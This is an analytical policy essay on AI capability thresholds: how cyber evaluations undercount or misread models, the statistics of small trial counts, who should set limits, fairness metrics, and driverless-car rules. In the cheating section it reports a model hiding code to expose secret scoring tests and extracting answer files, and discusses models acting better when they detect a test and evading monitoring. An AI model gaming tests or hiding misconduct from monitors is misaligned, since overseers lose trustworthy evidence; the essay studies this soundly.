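Testers often deliberately restrict the models they test. AISI tracks how long a cyber task a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and that this cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. Even with it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the cap, the model also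 solved the sixth on every attempt.

AI systems could still do better on The Last Ones with more than the 100 million tokens allowed. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

A fixed number of tokens also buys very different amounts of work for the same money. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with the first, a criminal could make 71 with the second. If a cheap model had only a 1% chance of success per run, 71 independent runs would give

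1 − 0.99⁷¹ = 51%.

DeepSeek's model doesn't get very far in this attack. But testers who compare models at equal token budgets can easily underrate a cheap model that attackers will run repeatedly.

The model itself may change after the test. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview's two scores on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 and later 6 of 10, came from different versions of the model. Ten runs are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the difference, but the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before. A developer that tests one version and releases a later one is relying on a result from the earlier version.

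### Cheating and test awareness

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model repeatedly cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same setup.

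The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

- as failures, which is its usual rule: 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40;
- left out: 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400;
- as successes: more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

If a regulator had set the limit at 50 hours, the model would have fallen above or below it depending on the marking rule. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself, because it saw nothing extraordinary in other scores supplied by OpenAI or in the long-term trend. That conclusion was sensible, but METR's own test provided little support for it.

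A model may also perform worse, or behave better, because it detects signs of a test. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not estimate how much this changed the results. The effect could be large. Suppose a model takes some forbidden action in 1% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the action in those. It would act normally in only 100 of 1,000 trials, so testers should expect to see the action once, and there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that they would never see it. In that case they would report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, although the real rate is 1%.

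More trials wouldn't help. With a million trials, the testers would measure a rate of 0.1% very precisely, but that rate would still be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Tests that become too easy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

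Perhaps nobody should have expected that, because AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have more than doubled while the designers were at work. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. Scores on other tests have also risen quickly. In the summer, the strongest models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score, according to SecurityWeek.

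A test that has become too easy can still show that a model exceeds a limit. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, with 95% confidence. But the test can't support a higher limit, because every stronger model will get the same score.

The speed of the change is a bigger problem for anyone setting limits. Suppose OpenAI had planned to tighten its safeguards when a model solved Zero Energy in 20% of runs and to stop work at 80%. Its models would have gone from never succeeding to always succeeding, with none in between to trigger the earlier step. This differs from Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", in which models pass the easy tests and nobody knows how dangerous they are.

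### Training toward the test

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A developer facing a capability threshold benefits from a low score, and could train its model to fail the listed tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones. Public tests are the easiest to aim at, which is also a concern with xAI's limit on dishonest answers.

A model rewarded in training for passing automatic checks may learn to fool them, even if no one intends it to. This is one plausible explanation for the cheating METR saw.

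Measures of good behaviour have the same weakness. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct reassuring in one respect, because it was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look better, so its training gave it less incentive to hide misconduct there. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said a few months later that GPT-6 Astra was far less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around safety restrictions. Either a real improvement or a greater ability to hide misconduct would produce that result. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish between the two, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so.

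### How much a small number of runs can show

Even a perfect test gives an uncertain answer if testers run it only a few times. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. This is far too expensive for long tasks. The median run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

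The same formula applies when the event is a successful attack. Anterola and colleagues put the chance of success below 5% for several models that never completed The Last Ones in ten runs. Ten failures are too few to show that, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row in one case out of twenty. It would take 59 failures in a row to support the 5% figure.

Results with a few successes are just as uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, which is compatible with any true success rate from about 3% to 56%. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's score as 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, but even the gap between 2 and 6 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

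### The cyber trigger proposed in July 2026

Anterola and colleagues accounted for some of this in their proposal. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model's rate of complete attacks on The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero. They would fix the token budget, the software around the model and the number of runs beforehand. They chose zero partly because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and partly because any other percentage would be easier to dispute.

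To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, they state the rule in terms of a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for finding the range of rates compatible with a count. The safeguards apply when the lower end of the interval is above zero. But this condition adds nothing. The lower end is the rate at which a result at least as good would occur only 2.5% of the time, so for one success in n runs it solves

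1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025.

With ten runs, p is 0.25%, and with a thousand it is 0.0025%, but it is never zero. The rule therefore applies after any single success, just as it would if nobody had calculated an interval.

A rule that acts on one success is still defensible, because one genuine success shows that the model can complete the attack, and a criminal who can keep trying needs only one. The main concern is that the success might not be genuine, because the model found a bug in the simulation or the testers marked the run wrongly. Reading the record of the run protects against these errors better than calculating a confidence interval does.

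The number of runs strongly affects whether a model sets off the rule. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 41% chance of doing so in 5 runs, 65% in 10 and more than 99% in 50. Anterola and colleagues want the number registered in advance but don't say what it should be. A company free to choose it would have a reason to choose a small one.

A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, which takes three successes in ten runs. The table applies both rules to published scores, all with 100 million tokens.

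| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval | Above zero? | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5, first score | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5, later score | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Best score reported by August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | Yes | Yes |

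The original rule groups Kimi K3 with more capable models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, but on average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never gained full control of a target in ExploitBench. There is still a case for including it, because its developer planned to publish its weights, and a trigger of this kind is useful only if it applies before publication.

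Under the stricter rule, the result for GPT-5.5 depends on which score is used. The rule would also usually miss a model with a true success rate of 20%, which would get at least three successes in ten runs only 32% of the time. Requiring at least seven successes in 50 runs would catch the same model 90% of the time, with about the same protection against false alarms. At $85 a run, the model usage would cost $4,250, which seems low enough to justify the extra runs, even allowing for the staff who must check the results. But someone would have to defend the 5% figure, an argument Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid.

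Their lowest level no longer separates frontier models from the rest, since five models had passed it by August, including Kimi K3. They propose two higher levels, one for finding unknown flaws and one for breaking into well-defended networks. Systems built from several AI agents may already have reached the first for open-source software, where one such system found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Zero Energy would be a natural test for the second, and two models have solved it.

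### Allowing for error

The case for test-based limits doesn't depend on perfect tests, because a regulator can leave a safety margin between the limit and the level believed to be dangerous. An engineer who isn't sure how much weight a bridge can bear does the same by posting a lower weight limit.

One way to build in a margin is to require safeguards unless the developer can show that the model's success rate is below the limit. If the limit is 20%, GPT-5.5 would need safeguards after its two successes in ten runs. So would a model that failed all ten, because it would take 14 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 20%. This gives the developer a reason to pay for more runs. If safeguards applied only when the lower end of the interval was above 20%, GPT-5.5 wouldn't need any, and the developer would have a reason to avoid more runs.

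This margin covers only bad luck. Testers can allow for clever attackers by giving the model more time and better tools than most criminals would have. They can allow for progress by testing more often, but any margin that relies on scores rising gradually would not protect against a jump like the one on Zero Energy.

Fixed protocols deal with a different problem, the temptation to choose the method after seeing the result. A protocol should set the budget, the number of runs, and how to count cheating and unfinished runs, since METR's experience shows that the results can depend heavily on how these are counted. But a frozen method falls behind what attackers do. Testers could therefore use a frozen test to compare models and a separate test, in which they try everything they can think of, to decide whether a limit applies.

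Running several independent tests also helps. AISI and Irregular used different challenges and both found GPT-6 Astra far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a bug in one test is unlikely to explain the improvement. Their results give different impressions of how much Astra still cannot do. But a model that detects that one test environment is artificial may well detect it in the other too, and then both results would be wrong.

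Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a particular result, but they still work under terms the developer sets. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Outside testers also have little time. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and the median successful run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours.

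Developers can also treat doubtful cases as crossings. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High level for biological and chemical weapons, but applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does the same for all three models in that family, including the smallest and cheapest, for both cyberattacks and biology. This works because OpenAI can apply the safeguards and still sell the models. If the consequence were to stop development, a company would have to stop whenever its tests were inconclusive, and few would agree to such a rule. Treating doubtful cases as crossings also means that the High level no longer helps to tell OpenAI's models apart.

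### Which limits the tests can support

With these precautions, tests are reliable enough for a limit that triggers closer scrutiny or affordable safeguards, because one genuine success is strong evidence of an ability and a false alarm does little harm. Tests also suit limits on common errors in ordinary work, such as a welfare agency's mistaken decisions, because testers can collect thousands of realistic cases and the system has no obvious reason to treat them differently from real ones.

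A low score is much less useful than a high one. A developer who wants to drop a safeguard because the model failed a test should have to show that it failed by a wide margin, over many runs, with generous tools and a budget well above what an attacker would spend. Zero successes in ten runs is not enough, and few published cyber scores meet this standard.

No affordable number of tests before release is enough to support a limit on rare disasters, or on conduct that a model might change under observation. Records of real use could supply the missing trials. A company whose model handles a million sessions a day has records of three million after three days. If its monitoring catches every forbidden action and finds none, the true rate is probably below one in a million. If the monitoring misses half of them, the bound doubles to two in a million, and if the model has learned to evade the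 monitoring, there is no bound. These records exist only once the model is in use, so they can help a company decide whether to keep running it but not whether to release it.

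## Who decides when people disagree about what to monitor

Even with better tests, a regulator would have to decide which dangers to test for and how many failures to accept. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, notes that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to flag claims that may be fraudulent. One official wants to monitor the fraud it misses, and another wants to monitor the honest claimants it flags. If they agree to monitor the honest claimants, they may still disagree about which rate to use, since 40 wrongly flagged people could be 20% of everyone flagged but only 5% of all honest claimants. And if they choose the second rate, they may disagree about whether 5% is acceptable.

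### Which harms to watch

Two committees of the British Parliament reported on AI in the autumn of 2026, and they focused on different risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and cameras that recognise people's faces in public without their consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) covers dangers such as AI agents that break out of test environments, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though it also has a chapter on digital rights.

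A third committee, in the House of Lords, complained in 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The committee wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term security and social risks.

These choices matter because testers are scarce. The AISI staff who spent five months building Zero Energy could not spend those months checking whether facial recognition makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others.

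Evidence can settle part of the dispute. If no model could help anyone make a biological weapon, nobody would need to monitor models for that ability. But a member of the human rights committee could accept everything the business committee believes about epidemics and still put discrimination first, on the grounds that it is wronging identifiable people now.

### How to count them

Deciding what to count involves values as well as statistics, as a dispute about criminal justice shows. American courts used a score that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. The company that sold the score replied that a high rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

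Both could be right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever the groups have different base rates and the score makes mistakes. (A group's base rate is the share of its members who are true cases, such as people who go on to reoffend.)

To see why, suppose the welfare system checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, say half of group A's claims and a fifth of group B's are fraudulent. In both groups, the system finds 80% of the fraudulent claims, and 80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent, a share called its precision.

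| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Honest claims in total | 500 | 800 |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the false-positive rate. An honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. In general,

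false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of true cases found,

where p is the base rate. For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%.

The agency could equalize the false-positive rates by flagging 160 honest claims in group B instead of 40. But then only half of that group's flags would be correct, and 120 more honest people would face an investigation. More data wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made the system perfect. The base rates may also be unreliable, because an agency that investigates one group more often will find more of that group's fraud.

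Whether the system is legal can therefore depend on the metric. It would meet a rule requiring at least 75% precision in every group but break a rule capping each group's false-positive rate at 10%. Whoever chooses between those rules also determines who is harmed by the system's mistakes.

Tests of frontier models involve similar choices. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a dangerous task during a test of its abilities. The refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's ability but avoids missing a danger.

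Suppose a model breaks into 12 of the 100 practice networks, refuses to attack 10 and fails on the other 78. If the limit is 15, the model stays below it with a score of 12 when testers count refusals as failures, but exceeds it with a score of 22 when they count refusals as successes. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI doesn't distinguish this choice from a technical decision and that no rule requires the company to do so.

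### How much is too much

People can agree on which harm to monitor and how to measure it but still disagree about when it becomes intolerable. In their 2025 review of company frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A terrorist cyberattack that killed nobody but caused $20 billion in damage would far exceed xAI's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. It was also unclear what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept.

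Researchers find it just as hard to choose a figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The researchers first defined a catastrophic financial loss as at least $10 billion. They raised this to $100 billion after a pilot showed it was too low, because some estimates put the damage AI already does above $10 billion. They left the category below it, "severe", at $100 million to $10 billion.

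A loss of $50 billion now falls into neither category. Anterola and colleagues estimated the yearly harm from public access to Claude Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion. That amount also falls into neither category, though it would have counted as catastrophic under the original definition.

### What 166 experts said

In a 2024 survey, Schuett and colleagues asked who should set thresholds. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 were researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part could rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and between 126 and 128 people answered those about who should decide.

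| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that might include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants most wanted whoever decides to consult academic and research institutions (a score of 1.43). Civil society, intergovernmental organisations, AI companies and the people most affected all scored above 1, while the general public scored lowest, at 0.66. The participants were the kind of people who sit on expert panels, which may partly explain why they favoured panels and academics.

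They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56), and nearly as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They rated three methods for choosing a tolerable level of risk almost equally: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Starr's method, which looks at the risks people accept in everyday life, scored −0.02. The average was exactly zero on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release.

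Private-sector participants slightly opposed using training compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other participants supported it (0.79). The private-sector group also opposed separate thresholds for models with downloadable weights (−0.42 against 0.52) and was less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These answers fit the companies' commercial interests, but people who build models may know more about the weaknesses of compute as a measure. The comparison is rough because only about a fifth of participants came from the private sector.

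The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so a participant who opposed them all could show this in the fixed answers only by disagreeing with each proposed type. Four participants complained that these answers didn't suit people who rejected the survey's assumptions, and some used the comment boxes to question thresholds altogether. The averages are therefore better evidence of what experts think any thresholds should be like than of whether they want thresholds at all.

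Participants' answers also depended on the wording. They supported a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25) and another for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), but were neutral about a system with exactly those two tiers (0.02). Some may have wanted more than two tiers. The answers predate California's law and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, either of which could have changed people's minds about whom to trust.

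### Companies that set their own limits

Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they can replace a broken test within days. But they have an incentive to set lax limits, because other people would bear most of the harm.

Consulting outsiders could correct for this, but Stelling and colleagues found little sign that companies do so. None of the twelve companies documented a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. The scores are based on written policies, so a company may have consulted people without recording it, but then outsiders couldn't tell whom it consulted or whether it took their advice into account.

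### Governments and their regulators

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from research institutions. Voters can then remove the decision-makers if they accept too much risk, which isn't possible when a company's board decides.

The committee, whose members come from three parties, published its conclusions on 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and listed the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds first. That order is sensible because several of the other gaps are missing powers, such as the power to inspect models or halt their deployment, and an official with those powers would still need to know what level of harm justifies using them.

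Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. The committee doubts that any single approach would be enough, and suggests that five may be necessary:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights, with remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

It is already collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure such a convention in 2027, when the country holds the G20 presidency.

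Governments often lack the knowledge they need to set limits well. AISI tests models only when their developers agree, and the committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Anthropic, for example, was free to decide how much outside evaluation to accept. Martino Lena reports that it did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, its chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

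Governments also have their own interests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, which gives ministers a reason to prefer lenient limits. The committee thinks the government has concentrated on growth, but credits ministers with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security.

Officials can also grow too close to the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. The Lords committee warned in 2024 that this risk was "real and growing". Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) that Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, after taking a senior role at Anthropic. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked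 what safeguards were in place. ARIA doesn't set limits for AI, but a body that did would face the same problem if its leaders also worked for developers.

Parliament could leave the details to specialists. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* recommends a narrow, flexible law that allows technical decisions to be delegated, and it counts thresholds and evaluation metrics among those decisions. It also recommends that AISI not become a regulator, to protect its reputation as an independent technical body. Specialists are better placed than MPs to design a test, but the welfare example shows that choosing a metric can mean choosing who gets wrongly accused, so Parliament would be delegating some moral decisions along with the technical ones. It could instead ask the specialists to explain what each metric implies and then make the choice itself.

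### Panels of experts

A panel can bring together knowledge that companies and governments hold separately. Its members may also be freer to disagree with a company than the company's own staff are, although many AI experts work for developers or receive money from them.

Choosing the panel's members is harder. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning more might make them worry more. But people who are already worried may also choose to study safety, in which case filling a panel with safety specialists would mostly mean picking people who were worried to begin with.

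Suppose some specialists put the chance of a disaster at 10% and others at 0.1%. On a panel of seven, the median estimate is 10% if four members come from the first group, but 0.1% if only three do. If the other six members are evenly split, the official who picks the seventh would in effect set the limit.

### The public

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept. Ordinary people would bear much of the harm from AI systems, and no technical qualification makes one person's judgment about acceptable risk more legitimate than another's. The members of an assembly are residents, usually chosen by lot, who hear from specialists and deliberate before making recommendations. This takes time, but decisions about values rarely have to be made in an emergency.

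One of its examples is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies. That is encouraging, but the convention started with an existing target, whereas a citizens' assembly on acceptable AI risk would have to help choose one.

Recent assemblies on AI have dealt with broader questions. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one held in Switzerland in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 residents of the French-speaking region. The participants identified five major issues and set two objectives for each. They also thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and urged the authorities to act without delay. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day meeting of 99 people in spring 2026, which led to recommendations on skills,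 infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

Priorities like these can help a regulator decide which harms to watch. To get a limit, organisers would have to ask a much narrower question, such as whether a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is acceptable in return for cheaper medicines. People might answer differently if the same risk were described as about 1 in 1,400 over a 70-year lifetime. Organisers would also need to state what people would have to give up for greater safety, a trade-off that respondents to surveys like Fischhoff's can ignore.

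Some experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. An assembly can learn from specialists, but whoever chooses the specialists gains some of the influence the assembly was supposed to give citizens.

### Courts

A judge can decide a particular case on the evidence both sides present, without choosing a numerical limit in advance. The court can also order a company to produce documents it wouldn't volunteer. Judges have more protection from political and commercial pressure than most regulators. A British court supplied the rule about grossly disproportionate costs that safety inspectors still use.

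A court can rule only after someone sues. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Judges may also know little about AI and have to rely on expert witnesses whom the parties pay. A court usually rules after the harm has happened. Such rulings can still help with a series of wrongful benefit decisions, because each one can prevent later mistakes, but they offer little protection against an epidemic.

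### Acting before everyone agrees

People who can't agree on a limit may still agree on what to measure. The welfare agency could publish four numbers for each group: fraudulent claims flagged, fraudulent claims missed, honest claims flagged and honest claims cleared. Anyone could then calculate precision, the false-positive rate or some other metric, so the agency wouldn't have to settle which metric is fairest before publishing. Developers could likewise report successes, failures, refusals and suspected cheating separately.

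Martino Lena proposes something similar for the judgments behind the numbers. The EU's AI Office would keep a public list of where developers have to make value judgments, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each developer would explain its choice at each point, and the Office could see which companies were consistent outliers. The Office wouldn't prescribe those choices, because Martino Lena thinks AI moves too fast for regulators to set fixed safety standards. The weakness is that a company could disclose a poor choice and keep it, though critics would at least know what to challenge.

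When a danger seems too urgent for measurement alone, a regulator can set a provisional limit with a date for reviewing it. Schuett and colleagues' participants strongly supported regular updates (1.47), and the NRC tried out its nuclear safety goals for two years before making them final. For AI, two years may be too long. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows almost sixfold in one year:

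2^(12 / 4.7) = 5.9.

The regulator must also decide whether the limit expires or stays in force if the reviewers can't agree. Its opponents can win by delaying if it expires, and its supporters can if it stays. A regulator that cares more about preventing harm than about the cost of unnecessary safeguards should keep the limit in force, but developers would then want a firm promise that the review will take place.

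People can also support the same rule for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". The two analysts who put the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack at 1% and 0.05% disagreed about access checks that cost $2 million. But they would both approve a simpler check that cost $200,000 and stopped half of such attacks, without settling who is right about the danger, because the more worried analyst would expect it to save $5 million and the other $250,000.

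The two parliamentary committees came close to an agreement of this kind. The human rights committee wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it, and complains that the law doesn't target the people who create AI systems. The business committee lists different dangers but suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which members of both committees could vote for.

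They might disagree as soon as they face a hard case. For example, a developer might try to prevent cyberattacks by checking every customer's identity and keeping records of what they ask its model. Someone worried mainly about hackers would welcome this, while someone worried mainly about privacy might see the records as a harm the developer has a duty to prevent. Parliament, a regulator or a judge would then have to decide which harm matters more.

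## What happened where AI systems already face numeric limits

Regulators, industry groups and companies have already set numeric limits for driverless cars, hiring software and chatbots, without waiting for everyone to agree. Four of these cases show how the outcome depends on who chooses the metric, how they set the limit and who checks it.

### Driverless cars

The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles set limits on particular manoeuvres and, in a footnote, give an "indicative" target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The Commission drew the target from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and may use a different metric if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

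No manufacturer could prove before launch that it met the target. By the 3/n rule, its cars would have to drive for 30 million hours without a death, which is 600 million miles at an average of 20 miles an hour. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made a similar calculation in 2016, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

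The limits on manoeuvres are much easier to test. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a driverless car that is going faster. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the difference in speed, β the strongest braking, ρ the time the car takes to start braking and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the rules assume braking of 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If the car is 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) faster than the other vehicle, the limit is

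16.7 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard, so its limit is 3.63 seconds. Inspectors can check either figure on a test track. A manufacturer may replace the standard assumptions with its own only if it documents them and supports them with data from the road. The approval authority verifies the manufacturer's safety argument through spot checks and tests.

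On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Bennett Jones writes in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and can't rely on software that modifies itself while driving. Manufacturers must present a safety case, have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles on the road and report the results (UN News, 2026).

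An earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping defines "careful" in numbers. It models a driver who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger when another car cuts in, and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres in that time, whereas the driverless car in the European formula travels less than 2 metres before it starts to brake.

Crash records allow a comparison with the average driver instead. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average drivers would have been over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Luck can't explain the gap. Even if Waymo's true average over that distance were 8.8 crashes, the highest figure compatible with 3 at 95% confidence,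 the reduction would still be about 85%. The average for human drivers includes drunk and reckless ones, so a careful driver would be harder to beat, but the gap is large enough that Waymo's cars could well be safer than a careful driver too.

Whether a driverless car is safer than human drivers can depend on which city's drivers are the baseline. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, and 1.95 in Phoenix. A driverless car with 3 per million would have less than half the injury crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco, but a rate about 50% higher than that of drivers in Phoenix. An overall figure can also hide weaker performance in some types of crash. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

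Waymo does the analysis itself, but it doesn't control which crashes count. The US road safety regulator requires every operator to report crashes, including minor ones, and can investigate if the reports look wrong. Waymo publishes the list of reports it used so that others can repeat the calculation. The results apply only to the kind of driving Waymo's cars do. The human baseline excludes motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on city streets mapped in advance.

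Waymo's record is not yet enough to establish its death rate. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes this one. A single death raises the mileage needed under RAND's method from 275 million to about 435 million.

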